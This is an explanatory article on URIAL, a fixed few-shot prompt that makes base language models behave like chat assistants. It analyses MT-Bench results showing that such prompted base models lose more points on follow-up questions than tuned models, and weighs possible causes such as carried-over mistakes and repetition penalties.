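# How base language models prompted to act as assistants handle follow-up questions

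## How a prompt turns a base model into a chat assistant

In-context alignment makes a base language model, which has only learned to predict text, behave as a chat assistant by using a prompt, without changing the model itself. The prompt gives a few sample questions and answers followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern by answering it. On a first question, this method can do nearly as well as an assistant specially trained for the job. It does worse on a follow-up question, and researchers care about this difference because it bears on whether chat assistants get their abilities from the enormous first round of training on text or from the later training that makes a model an assistant.

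### Base models and post-training

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software generates a passage by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. The result is called a base model.

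A base model continues documents, and in documents an answer does not always follow a question. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, points to web pages that list one question after another with no replies. A model that has learned from such pages may well respond to a question with more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe four habits of base models given a bare instruction: they repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. These are all ways of continuing a document, and they make a base model a poor assistant. In Han's test on 300 bare prompts, GPT-4, as judge, preferred the replies of Llama-2 13B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, to those of an older OpenAI assistant only 11.4% of the time.

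Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant. At the time of these studies, it usually had two stages. In instruction fine-tuning, developers update the model's weights on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, use it to score the assistant's replies, and adjust the assistant's weights to raise those scores. The result is a tuned model such as Llama-2-chat, Meta's assistant version of Llama-2.

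To measure how much post-training changes a model, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, over 1,000 examples, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most disagreements came early in the answer and involved stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while the two models mostly agreed on the words that conveyed facts. Because the base model was always given the tuned model's preceding words, the test doesn't show how it would continue after a bad start of its own. But the result suggests that, given the right kind of opening, a base model might continue much as a tuned one would.

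### The parts of the URIAL prompt

URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment") is the prompt that Lin and colleagues built on this idea. It is a plain text document of 1,011 tokens, or 671 words, and it stays the same whatever the user asks. The appendix to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* prints it in full. The first lines describe the text below them as "a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant (you)", with each user message under the label "# Query:" and each response under the label "# Answer:". The rules that follow call for helpful, honest, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, forbid false or harmful content, and permit the assistant to refuse controversial topics. Lin and colleagues took these rules from Meta's instructions for Llama-2-chat.

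Three exemplars follow, each with one question and one answer:

- A user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer declines, with sympathy, and suggests talking to someone or going to the police.
- A user asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The answer gives six numbered techniques and a warning about coercion.
- A user asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer explains five of them, again in a numbered list.

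Three backticks open and close each question and answer, so the model can easily imitate where each begins and ends. All the answers begin with a greeting, and the two longer ones continue with numbered points and end with a friendly closing. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, which is the "restyling" in the method's name, because they had noticed that people often dislike answers generated from plainer examples even when the facts are right.

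Much of the improvement seems to come from the exemplars' style. On the URIAL paper's own test, scored out of 5, Llama-2-7b got 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with three plain exemplars and 4.33 with URIAL. URIAL also adds the rules, so this comparison does not separate their effect from that of the style. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a later Mistral base model with every subset of the three exemplars, with and without the rules. The rules made no significant difference to the scores.

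None of the exemplars contains a follow-up. Even the detective answer, which ends with "Is there anything else you would like to know?", is followed by a question about renewable energy.

The prompt did very well for its time on single questions. The paper's test, just-eval-instruct, has 1,000 instructions. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5, scoring 800 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement and the other 200 for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70b with URIAL also beat its tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the smaller Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored lower than its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Mistral models, they called 71.1% of them ties and preferred URIAL in 20.0%.

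These results are from 2023, on models that newer ones have overtaken, and even then they depended on how the models were compared. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked Llama-2-7b 434 short questions on controversial topics. GPT-4 rated the base model with URIAL 4.00 for helpfulness and the tuned version 4.78. In the original test, the base model with URIAL had scored higher, at 4.22 against 4.10. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues ran tuned models with the developers' recommended instructions, which they acknowledge may make a model more cautious and less helpful.

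### From the first question to the follow-up

A conversation that Lin and colleagues had with Llama-2-7b shows how this works. The user first asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The software takes the fixed prompt and adds the label "# Query:", the user's message and the label "# Answer:". The document ends there. It already contains three examples of that label followed by a similar kind of answer, so the most probable continuation is a fourth. The model writes one, with a greeting, the ingredients, six numbered steps and an offer of further help.

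The model has to stop after writing its answer, but nothing in pretraining makes a base model stop there. Everywhere else in the document, an answer is followed by another "# Query:" label and another question. Unless something stops it, the model is likely to write the user's next message itself, answer it, and continue until it reaches a length limit.

The usual remedy is a stop string, a piece of text at which the software cuts off generation. *BaseChat* (2024), a web page where anyone can talk to base models through URIAL, uses three stop strings in its Hugging Face version: the two labels and the three double quotation marks that replace the original backticks around questions and answers. After each new token, the program checks whether the answer so far, including that token, contains any of the three. If it does, the program drops the token, ends the answer and trims stray quotation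 marks from the end. Han's earlier system similarly cut the text wherever a new line began with "Question:".

A tuned model has less need of a stop string, since it has learned in post-training to produce its own end marker. A stop string ends the reply wherever its characters appear, whether or not the answer is complete, so it can cut a good answer short. In BaseChat, a reply containing Python code would end at the first triple-quoted comment. The base model also still tends to write both sides of the conversation, and the stop string only hides the result from the user.

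After trimming the answer, the program adds the question and answer to the chat history and waits. The user thanks the assistant, says they would like to make "it" a bit more special and unique, and asks for suggestions. The model's only memory of earlier replies is the text it receives, so the program has to send everything again in a longer document. The table shows the two documents side by side.

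| Place in the document | When the user asks for the recipe | When the user asks the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Description of the document, and rules | Unchanged |
| First pair | Torturing a friend; a refusal | Unchanged |
| Second pair | Questioning a suspect; six techniques | Unchanged |
| Third pair | Renewable energy; five types | Unchanged |
| Fourth pair | Request for a Bloody Mary recipe; answer still to come | The same request, now with the model's six-step recipe |
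| Fifth pair | Absent | Request to make "it" more special; answer still to come |

In the second document, the fourth pair has the same labels and the same marks around the text as the three before it. Its answer is also in the same style, because the model copied that style from the examples. Lin and colleagues describe this procedure as appending the earlier chat as new in-context examples. No line marks where the examples end and the real conversation begins. Someone reading the document for the first time would see four complete exchanges and a fifth question, all under a heading that describes them as a list of conversations. They could tell only from the content that the fifth question continues the fourth exchange and that the first three exchanges are unrelated to it or to each other.

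For a tuned model, the code instead passes the history as a list of messages, and the model's own chat format marks which came from the user and which from the assistant. This input contains no exemplars, so the real history can't be confused with them.

In this case, Llama-2-7b did connect the follow-up to the previous exchange, without which the word "it" had no meaning. The model replied with nine ways to improve a Bloody Mary, including fresh lime juice and a slice of bacon. When the user then said that friends had loved the drink, the model replied with two short sentences of thanks and no list, although none of the exemplars contained such a reply. When the user finally asked for a name for the drink, the model suggested ten.

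The second and fourth replies in the conversation both begin with "Hello!", as an exemplar answer does. Of the ten names, one is "The Bloody Mary" and six more add an adjective after those words. A small model of 2023 might have produced weak names under any prompt, but the repeated greeting is easier to trace to the exemplars, where every question is the first one from its user.

### The claim that the prompt handles conversation

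Lin and colleagues say in their paper that URIAL can handle multi-turn conversations. Their evidence is the four-message Bloody Mary exchange, from which they also inferred that the conversational ability of tuned models "might be largely from the base models themselves". The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) repeats the multi-turn claim on its project page for the work.

The evidence on multi-turn chat is still thin. A single conversation, chosen by the authors, can show that a base model under this prompt is able to use an earlier exchange, but not how often it does so or how the tuned version of the same model would have handled the same four messages. Scores on the 1,000 instructions of just-eval-instruct could not show this either, because the graders saw one query and one output at a time. About 8% of those instructions came from MT-Bench, whose conversations have a second turn, but URIAL's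 high scores were for isolated answers. Zhao and colleagues also complained that the original work had shown multi-turn chat without measuring its quality. When AI2 later added MT-Bench results to the project's code repository, all eleven base models listed there scored lower on the second turn than on the first.

Han's system chose examples for each prompt instead of using a fixed set. It searched 9,716 opening messages from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations, and placed about nine of the most similar ones before the user's question, each with a reply. Han had replaced the original replies with answers from ChatGPT, partly to make the style more consistent and partly "to weaken the multi-turn patterns" in the collection. The examples raised Llama-2 13B's win rate against the OpenAI assistant from 11.4% to 78.4%, close to the 84.1% that Llama-2-chat reached at the same size.

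Removing most traces of conversation from the prompt was a sensible choice for a test of single questions. A reply from the middle of a long conversation can depend on context that the exemplar leaves out, and a model that imitates it may start a dialogue when the user wants one answer. Han's good results therefore came from a prompt that, like URIAL's, showed the model a series of self-contained exchanges. Han listed support for multi-turn dialogue among the open questions.

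### What a successful prompt can show

A prompt does not change a base model's weights. If a thousand tokens of rules and examples are enough to make the model behave like a tuned one, then the ability was very probably there already, and post-training mainly had to make it the default. Lake and colleagues state that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the capacity exists in the model. This idea supports the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects a style for talking to users.

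The argument is strongest for knowledge. URIAL contains nothing about cocktails, so whatever Llama-2-7b got right about the Bloody Mary came from pretraining. The argument is weaker for form, because the prompt includes examples of the form. A base model that writes numbered lists after reading two of them has shown only that it can imitate them. Some prompts also supply part of the content. In one experiment, Lake and colleagues gave the base model a summary of the tuned model's answer. The two models' answers then shared nearly as many words as separate answers from the tuned model share with each other (0.33 against 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 50 open-ended questions). This shows that the base model can write such an answer, but not whether it would have arrived at the content without the summary.

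The contents of pretraining data are also somewhat uncertain. Lin, introducing BaseChat, recommended talking to base models to discover what they had learned before any post-training, and mentioned that the base version of Llama-3-8B often generated claims that OpenAI had built it. This is probably because its pretraining data included text from or about ChatGPT. If so, a base model from 2024 may have been trained on many conversations with assistants, including follow-up questions. Its skill at handling follow-ups would still come from pretraining, but not from ordinary web pages alone.

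Follow-up questions test Lake and colleagues' principle harder than first questions do. To handle one well, a model has to work out what the user is referring to, keep what still holds from its earlier answer and change the rest. URIAL never demonstrates this, so a model that succeeds could not be just copying the exemplars, and its success would be better evidence of an ability from pretraining than another well-formatted list. Failure is harder to interpret because the principle only says that a prompt that evokes a capacity shows the capacity exists. A prompt that fails to evoke it may just be the wrong prompt. URIAL's may well be wrong for follow-ups, since every exemplar ends after one answer and the next question changes the subject.

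## How far scores fall on the second turn

In the published results that score the two turns separately, every base model prompted with URIAL scores lower on the follow-up than on the opening question, by roughly one to three points out of ten. Tuned models usually lose points too, but fewer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one benchmark, MT-Bench, so the meaning of a two-point drop depends on how that benchmark works.

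### How MT-Bench scores a conversation

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because standard tests hardly distinguished chat assistants from their base models, although people strongly preferred the assistants. Those tests mostly required short answers that a program could check. MT-Bench has 80 handwritten questions that are more open-ended, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction of information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. For each question, the user asks something, the model answers, and the user sends a follow-up.

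The follow-ups depend on the earlier exchange in different ways. One user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The model has to work from its own earlier answer to do this. Another user defines the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, asks for f(2), and then asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. The model has to use the function from the first question, and if it answered that question correctly, it already has a solution, because f(2) is 0. A third user asks how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate to one another and then says, "Now, explain them again like I'm five."

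*Orca 2* (2023), a paper on teaching small models to reason, points out that the user asks the same follow-up regardless of how the model answered the first question. For example, a model that wrote a broken blog post still has to rewrite that post.

A strong language model, originally GPT-4, then grades each answer from 1 to 10. The first-turn score averages the 80 opening answers, the second-turn score averages the 80 follow-up answers, and the overall score averages all 160. Follow-ups are harder to grade because the judge has to know what the assistant said before. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two assistants and put the two turns in separate prompts, it had trouble locating the earlier response. It did much better when they showed it the complete conversations and told it to focus on the second question.

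"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also compared GPT-4 with 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, who chose between pairs of answers. With ties left out, GPT-4's scores favored the same answer as a human 85% of the time on the first turn and 84% on the second. Two humans agreed with each other 81% and 82% of the time. The second-turn score therefore looks about as trustworthy as the first-turn score for ranking models. But measuring a fall between turns assumes that a 6 for a follow-up means the same as a 6 for an opening answer, and these agreement rates don't test that.

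A fall of nearly two points is about as large as the gap between Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B in the paper's own results. Averaged over both turns, Vicuna-13B, an early assistant fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, scored 6.39. Alpaca-13B, a weaker assistant built on the same base model, scored 4.53, and that base model, LLaMA-13B, scored 2.61. GPT-4 scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

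### Eleven base models on URIAL

The table that AI2 added to the URIAL repository has per-turn scores for eleven base models, all from 2023 or early 2024. The last column here shows the second-turn fall, which is the first-turn score minus the second-turn score.

| Base model with URIAL | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B | 7.19 | 6.16 | 1.03 |
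| OLMo-7B | 3.95 | 2.86 | 1.09 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.69 | 6.19 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 1.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 1.84 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.27 | 4.41 | 1.86 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.97 | 5.04 | 1.93 |
| Yi-6B | 5.96 | 3.99 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.08 | 2.86 | 2.22 |
| phi-2 (2.7B) | 7.04 | 4.66 | 2.38 |

Scores fall by an average of 1.68 points on the second turn, and some models fall further than others. On opening questions, phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, comes within 0.15 points of Yi-34B, which is more than ten times its size. On follow-ups it trails by 1.5 points, a gap that would not show up in single-question tests.

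OLMo-7B has one of the smallest falls, but its first-turn answers averaged only 3.95 and the lowest possible score is 1, so its score had little room to fall. A small raw fall is therefore not evidence of conversational skill when a model's first answers already scored poorly.

AI2 also listed two OpenAI assistants for reference. GPT-3.5 fell by 0.26 points, and GPT-4 rose from 8.96 to 9.03, so the follow-ups don't lower every model's score. But these were different and mostly much stronger models, so their scores don't show how much a tuned Llama-2-7B or a tuned Mistral would have lost on the same questions.

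### The excess over a tuned model

Zhao and colleagues, in a study first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, supplied the missing comparison. They put nine base models on URIAL next to the developers' own tuned versions. This makes it possible to subtract the fall that a tuned model suffers anyway, whether because the follow-ups are harder or because the judge marks them more strictly. The remainder is the excess fall:

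excess fall = (base turn 1 − base turn 2) − (tuned turn 1 − tuned turn 2)

With URIAL, the base version of Meta's Llama-3-70B (2024) scores 7.71 on opening questions and 5.09 on follow-ups, a fall of 2.62 points. The tuned version falls 0.45 points, from 8.96 to 8.51. The base model therefore falls 2.17 points more, which widens the tuned model's lead from 1.25 points on opening questions to 3.42 on follow-ups.

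| Model | Base with URIAL, turn 1 → turn 2 | Tuned, turn 1 → turn 2 | Excess fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 → 5.55 | 8.06 → 7.21 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 → 3.91 | 7.14 → 5.91 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (4-bit) | 8.28 → 7.14 | 8.78 → 8.25 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 → 6.61 | 7.37 → 7.03 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 → 5.86 | 7.31 → 6.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 → 5.31 | 8.27 → 7.73 | 1.10 |
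| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 → 4.65 | 8.29 → 7.42 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 → 5.09 | 8.96 → 8.51 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 → 5.04 | 8.96 → 9.03 | 2.99 |

In all nine pairs, the base model's score falls further than the tuned model's. The average fall is 1.82 points for base models and 0.63 for tuned models, so about a third of the typical fall is not specific to base models. In four pairs the excess is only around 0.6 points. Llama-2-7B, for example, falls by 1.84 points, but most of that fall also occurs in its tuned version, which loses 1.23.

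Two base models prompted with URIAL, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, score higher than their tuned versions on opening questions but lower on follow-ups. Both also scored higher than their tuned versions on the single questions in the original paper.

Zhao and colleagues measured the base scores themselves in only two of the nine rows. One is for Mixtral-8x22B, which they ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and the other is for GPT-4-Base, the untuned GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them research access. They took the other seven from the URIAL repository, along with tuned GPT-4's scores. Three of those seven base scores are also in the table of eleven above. All the models were tested on the same 80 conversations, so if those conversations happen to suit tuned models, every row will be biased in their favor.

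Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. When Zhao and colleagues ran the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 three times, its scores had standard deviations of 0.08 on the first turn and 0.05 on the second. Its score fell by an average of 0.74 in those runs, compared with 0.85 in the table. Noise of that size could change the order of the four smallest excesses but is too small to produce them.

Subtracting the tuned model's fall from the base model's is less reliable near the top of the scale. If a tuned model's first answers already average nearly 9, the scale leaves little room for higher scores, so the model's true fall may be larger than the measured one. This could somewhat inflate the excess for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Base, but it can't explain most of it, because both base models dropped from nearly 8 on the first turn to about 5 on follow-ups.

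### Stronger base models do not reliably fall less

Across Zhao and colleagues' nine base models, the first-turn score has almost no correlation (0.02) with how far the score falls on the second turn. In some families, the larger model falls less. Llama-2 falls by 1.84 points at 7B and 1.00 at 70B, and Yi falls by 1.97 at 6B and 1.03 at 34B. In Llama-3, the larger model falls more, by 2.62 points at 70B compared with 2.19 at 8B.

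Llama-3-70B is newer than Llama-2-70B and scores slightly higher on opening questions, 7.71 to 7.61. On follow-ups it scores much lower, 5.09 to 6.61, and also falls below Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4-Base scores lower still on follow-ups, at 5.04, below both 7B Mistral models. The tuned versions of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 have the two highest second-turn scores in the comparison, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the base versions' low follow-up scores.

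GPT-4-Base's category scores also suggest that it handles follow-ups poorly. With URIAL, it scored 6.90 in reasoning and 8.20 in extraction, about twice Llama-2-7B's scores with the same method. But it scored 5.93 in the humanities, compared with 8.08 for Llama-2-7B, and was slightly behind in roleplay, science and writing. GPT-4-Base is unlikely to know less history than a small Llama model, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. The category scores average both turns, so they can't prove that the follow-ups caused the low scores, but the overall drop from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04 on the second makes that likely.

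Being a stronger model doesn't in itself seem to cause a larger fall either. Mixtral-8x22B has the best base-model score on both turns and falls by only 1.14. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best exemplars may differ from one base model to another, which might be why URIAL does less well on newer models that weren't used to choose its exemplars. The excess falls partly support this idea. The excess averages 0.66 for the three models from the original paper (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1) and 1.46 for the other six. But the newer Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Mixtral-8x22B are at the bottom of the range, so being new to URIAL can't fully explain the excess.

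### Other measurements of the same models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, ran MT-Bench themselves on three sizes of Llama-2. They tested the base model with only the question, the base model with URIAL, and Meta's chat version.

| Llama-2 size | Base, question only | Base with URIAL | Tuned | Excess fall with URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.75 → 1.74 | 4.39 → 2.31 | 6.54 → 4.88 | 0.42 |
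| 13B | 2.96 → 2.05 | 4.71 → 2.78 | 6.71 → 5.05 | 0.27 |
| 70B | 4.05 → 2.88 | 6.34 → 4.34 | 6.65 → 5.98 | 1.33 |

At every size, the base model's score again falls further on the second turn than the tuned model's. At 70B, the base model with URIAL scores within about 0.3 points of the tuned model on opening questions but trails it by more than 1.6 points on follow-ups. Its second-turn score of 4.34 is lower than the tuned 7B model's.

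Only this table includes scores for the unprompted base model. Compared with that baseline, URIAL improved both turns in these runs, but it improved the first more. At 7B it raised the first-turn score by 1.64 points and the second by 0.57, and at 70B by 2.29 and 1.46. The unprompted models' scores fell less between turns, by about one point, but as with OLMo-7B this is mostly because their first-turn scores were already low.

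Huang and colleagues report lower scores than AI2 for the same base models on URIAL (4.39 against 5.75 for Llama-2-7B's opening answers), probably because decoding and judging differed. A bigger problem is that sources disagree about how much the excess differs between models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B are almost tied in Zhao and colleagues' table, at 0.61 and 0.66, but in Huang and colleagues' results the 70B model has about three times the excess of the 7B.

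The size of the excess depends partly on how the tuned model is run. Huang and colleagues also tested the chat versions with Meta's recommended system prompt. With it, the tuned 70B model's score fell from 6.61 to 5.21, more than twice its fall without the prompt, which cut the excess from 1.33 to 0.60. At 7B, the system prompt lowered the opening score more than the follow-up score, so the excess rose from 0.42 to 0.99. A choice unrelated to the base model can therefore move the excess by more than half a point in either direction, and can reverse which model size has the larger excess. The excess stayed above zero in all six comparisons.

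Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, repeated the URIAL test on three older base models with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-2-7B fell from 5.49 on the first turn to 3.91 on the second, Mistral-7B-v0.1 from 7.49 to 5.44, and OLMo-7B from 4.54 to 2.49. To improve on URIAL's prompt, they also tried three new sets of single-turn exemplars on each model. Scores fell in all nine combinations, by 1.04 to 2.57 points, so the fall is not specific to the three exemplars that Lin and colleagues wrote. Hua and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B-v0.1 with their prompt beat its tuned version on MT-Bench overall. The base model could still have fallen more than the tuned version on the second turn, because strong first answers can make up for weak follow-ups in the overall score.

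The measured fall for the same model varies from test to test. Llama-2-7B with URIAL fell by 1.84 points in AI2's table, 2.08 in Huang and colleagues' and 1.58 in Hua and colleagues'. OLMo-7B fell by 1.09 in one test and 2.05 in another. The tuned Llama-2-70B fell by 0.34 according to Zhao and colleagues, 0.46 according to *Orca 2* and 0.67 according to Huang and colleagues. So differences of half a point between two models are hardly worth interpreting. The excesses of two or three points for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Base are well outside this spread, but each rests on a single measurement of the base model, and OpenAI has never made GPT-4-Base generally available for others to check.

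### Newer models

The newest base model in any of these comparisons is Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the turn-by-turn comparison on a base model released in 2025 or 2026. Later research on URIAL has mostly tested it on isolated questions. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) used the single-question test from the original URIAL paper to compare URIAL with instruction tuning on Llama 3 models and on EuroLLM, a family trained for European languages. In English, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.85 out of 5 with URIAL and 4.62 when tuned, while EuroLLM-9B scored 4.27 and 4.29. EuroLLM-9B would be a good candidate for a test of follow-up questions, because its two versions score almost the same on single questions.

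Work on tuned models suggests that a later test would still need to include them for comparison. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chat models on conversations in which the user keeps adding requirements to a task, and scores fell as the requirements piled up. The later instructions were also more complex, so the decline is not due to conversation length alone.

*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out a series of requests with software tools, covers much more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, and every model lost most of its points at the first follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but its opening score of 57.6% was the lowest in the group. The judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that correctly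 reused them, and nobody has measured how much of the decline this explains. If tuned models of 2026 still lose points on follow-ups, a new base model's raw drop in score would overstate the weakness specific to that model, as it did for Llama-2-7B.

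## What else could lower the second-turn score

A base model could lose more points than its tuned version on follow-ups without being worse at conversation. Mistakes in its first answer could make its second worse, the researchers' settings could make follow-ups harder for it, or a few blank replies could lower an average over only 80 answers. Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but rarely on the models whose scores fell most.

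### Mistakes carried over from the first answer

A model's follow-up answer builds on its first answer, including any mistakes. In the MT-Bench question about f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, a model that wrongly computes f(2) as 6 has to solve f(x) = 0 from scratch, and its earlier result wrongly rules out the correct answer, x = 2. One mistake can therefore lower the scores on both turns. This happens to tuned models too, but most of the base models that Zhao and colleagues compared gave worse first answers than their tuned versions, so they probably had more mistakes to carry over. Subtracting the tuned model's drop in score from the base model's doesn't correct for that difference.

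The published scores suggest that carried-over mistakes are not the main cause. GPT-4-Base with URIAL and the tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored almost the same on opening questions (7.96 and 8.06), but on follow-ups GPT-4-Base lost 2.92 points and the tuned Mistral lost 0.85. Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 gave better first answers with URIAL than their tuned versions did, yet with URIAL their scores fell about 0.7 points more on follow-ups. Models with equal average scores can still make different kinds of mistakes, and one ruined first answer probably harms a follow-up more than small flaws in several. But the mistakes would have to be very different to explain a gap as large as GPT-4-Base's.

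A direct test would give every model the same first answer. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark for tuned models. They took single requests from AlpacaEval, an existing test of chat assistants, and put up to seven related user messages before each one. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every model continued from the same history. Each final request made sense by itself, so a model could also answer it without the history.

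GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of answers in two ways. In the "Self" comparison, it chose between a model's answer at the end of the conversation and the same model's answer to the request alone. A win rate below 50% means the model usually did worse in conversation. In the "Absolute" comparison, it always compared the model's answer with GPT-4's answer to the request alone, and the win rate was corrected for answer length.

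Nine of the ten tuned models had Self win rates below 50%, including Llama-3.1-8B at 40.2% and GPT-5.2 at 47.6%. So even with good earlier replies and a request that doesn't depend on them, tuned models usually did somewhat worse in conversation than alone. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't always agree, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.7% in conversation and 16.3% alone. One possible reason is that the Self comparison has no length correction, so a model that writes shorter answers in conversation could score below 50% even if those answers are no worse.

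Graf and colleagues also replaced the earlier replies with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, and tested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, each with different post-training. No win rate changed by more than 2 percentage points, so the quality of earlier replies hardly matters for self-contained requests. But MT-Bench follow-ups often ask the model to rewrite or extend its first answer, and in those cases a bad first answer could lower the second-turn score much more.

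Graf and colleagues did not test prompted base models. An experiment could do so by putting the tuned model's first answers into the URIAL document and having the base model write only the follow-up answers. If the excess drop in the second-turn score disappeared, mistakes carried over from the first answers would be the cause. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

### The repetition penalty

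Zhao and colleagues gave base models, but not tuned models, a repetition penalty of 1.15, the value in AI2's own MT-Bench script. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, and they added the penalty because this can make a base model get stuck repeating a phrase. Tuned models have less need of a penalty, and according to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent chat models largely do without one even under greedy decoding. The penalty could lower base models' second-turn scores because a follow-up often requires the model to reuse words from its first answer.

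For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, and software converts the logits into probabilities. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced a penalty that divides the logit of every token the model has already generated by a number θ, and they suggested a θ of about 1.2. But dividing a negative logit brings it closer to zero, which makes the token more likely. Current software therefore multiplies negative logits instead, as Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, explains. A token that has already appeared gets a new logit z′ in place of its old logit z:

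- z′ = z / θ, if z is zero or more
- z′ = z × θ, if z is negative

All other tokens keep their logits. A token that has appeared once gets the same penalty as one that has appeared fifty times.

The original repetition penalty counted only generated tokens. AI2's instructions for URIAL use vLLM, whose version also counts tokens in the prompt. According to vLLM's documentation, the repetition penalty depends on "the prompt and the generated text so far", while the presence and frequency penalties depend only on the generated text. The wording is the same in *Sampling Parameters*, the documentation for an offshoot called nm-vllm. On the follow-up question, the prompt contains the model's first answer, so the penalty applies to every word of that answer from the start of the second.

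In the Hawaii example from MT-Bench, suppose the original blog post contains the word "volcano" and the rewrite has reached "At dawn we climbed the". The logit for "volcano" is 20, and the logit for "mountain", which appears nowhere in the document, is 18. Without a penalty, "volcano" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "mountain". With a penalty of 1.15, the logit for "volcano" drops to 20 / 1.15 ≈ 17.4, so the software picks "mountain". When the model was writing the original post, the penalty didn't apply to "volcano" until the word had appeared once.

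Hollows derives a general rule for such cases. If the top token has already appeared and has a positive logit z, and the runner-up has not appeared, the penalty θ changes the choice whenever the gap between their logits is less than z(1 − 1/θ). For a logit of 20 and a penalty of 1.15, the threshold is about 2.6, so a token can lose its place even when it is 13 times as probable as the runner-up. If both tokens have appeared and both logits are positive, the penalty divides both logits by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

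A repetition penalty does little harm in a travel post, where the model can swap "volcano" for "mountain". It does more harm when the reply has to repeat something exactly, such as a name, a quotation or a variable in a program. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The model solved 59% of them without a penalty and 47% with a penalty of 1.1, which is milder than the one Zhao and colleagues used. Hollows also had the model write data in JSON, which uses the same brackets and quotation marks repeatedly. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. None of these tasks had a follow-up, but they show that a routine setting can damage text that requires repetition.

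The same penalty also affects some models more than others. Adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so nothing in training fixes how large the logits are overall. Dividing by 1.15 takes more off a large logit than a small one. In four of the five models whose logits Hollows measured, the median logit of the top token ranged from 13.3 to 24.8. At 13.3, a penalized word drops out of first place if it was less than about 6 times as probable as the runner-up. At 24.8, the threshold is about 25 times. Logit size could therefore explain some of the differences in how far base models' scores fall, although nobody appears to have checked this for the models in the URIAL comparisons.

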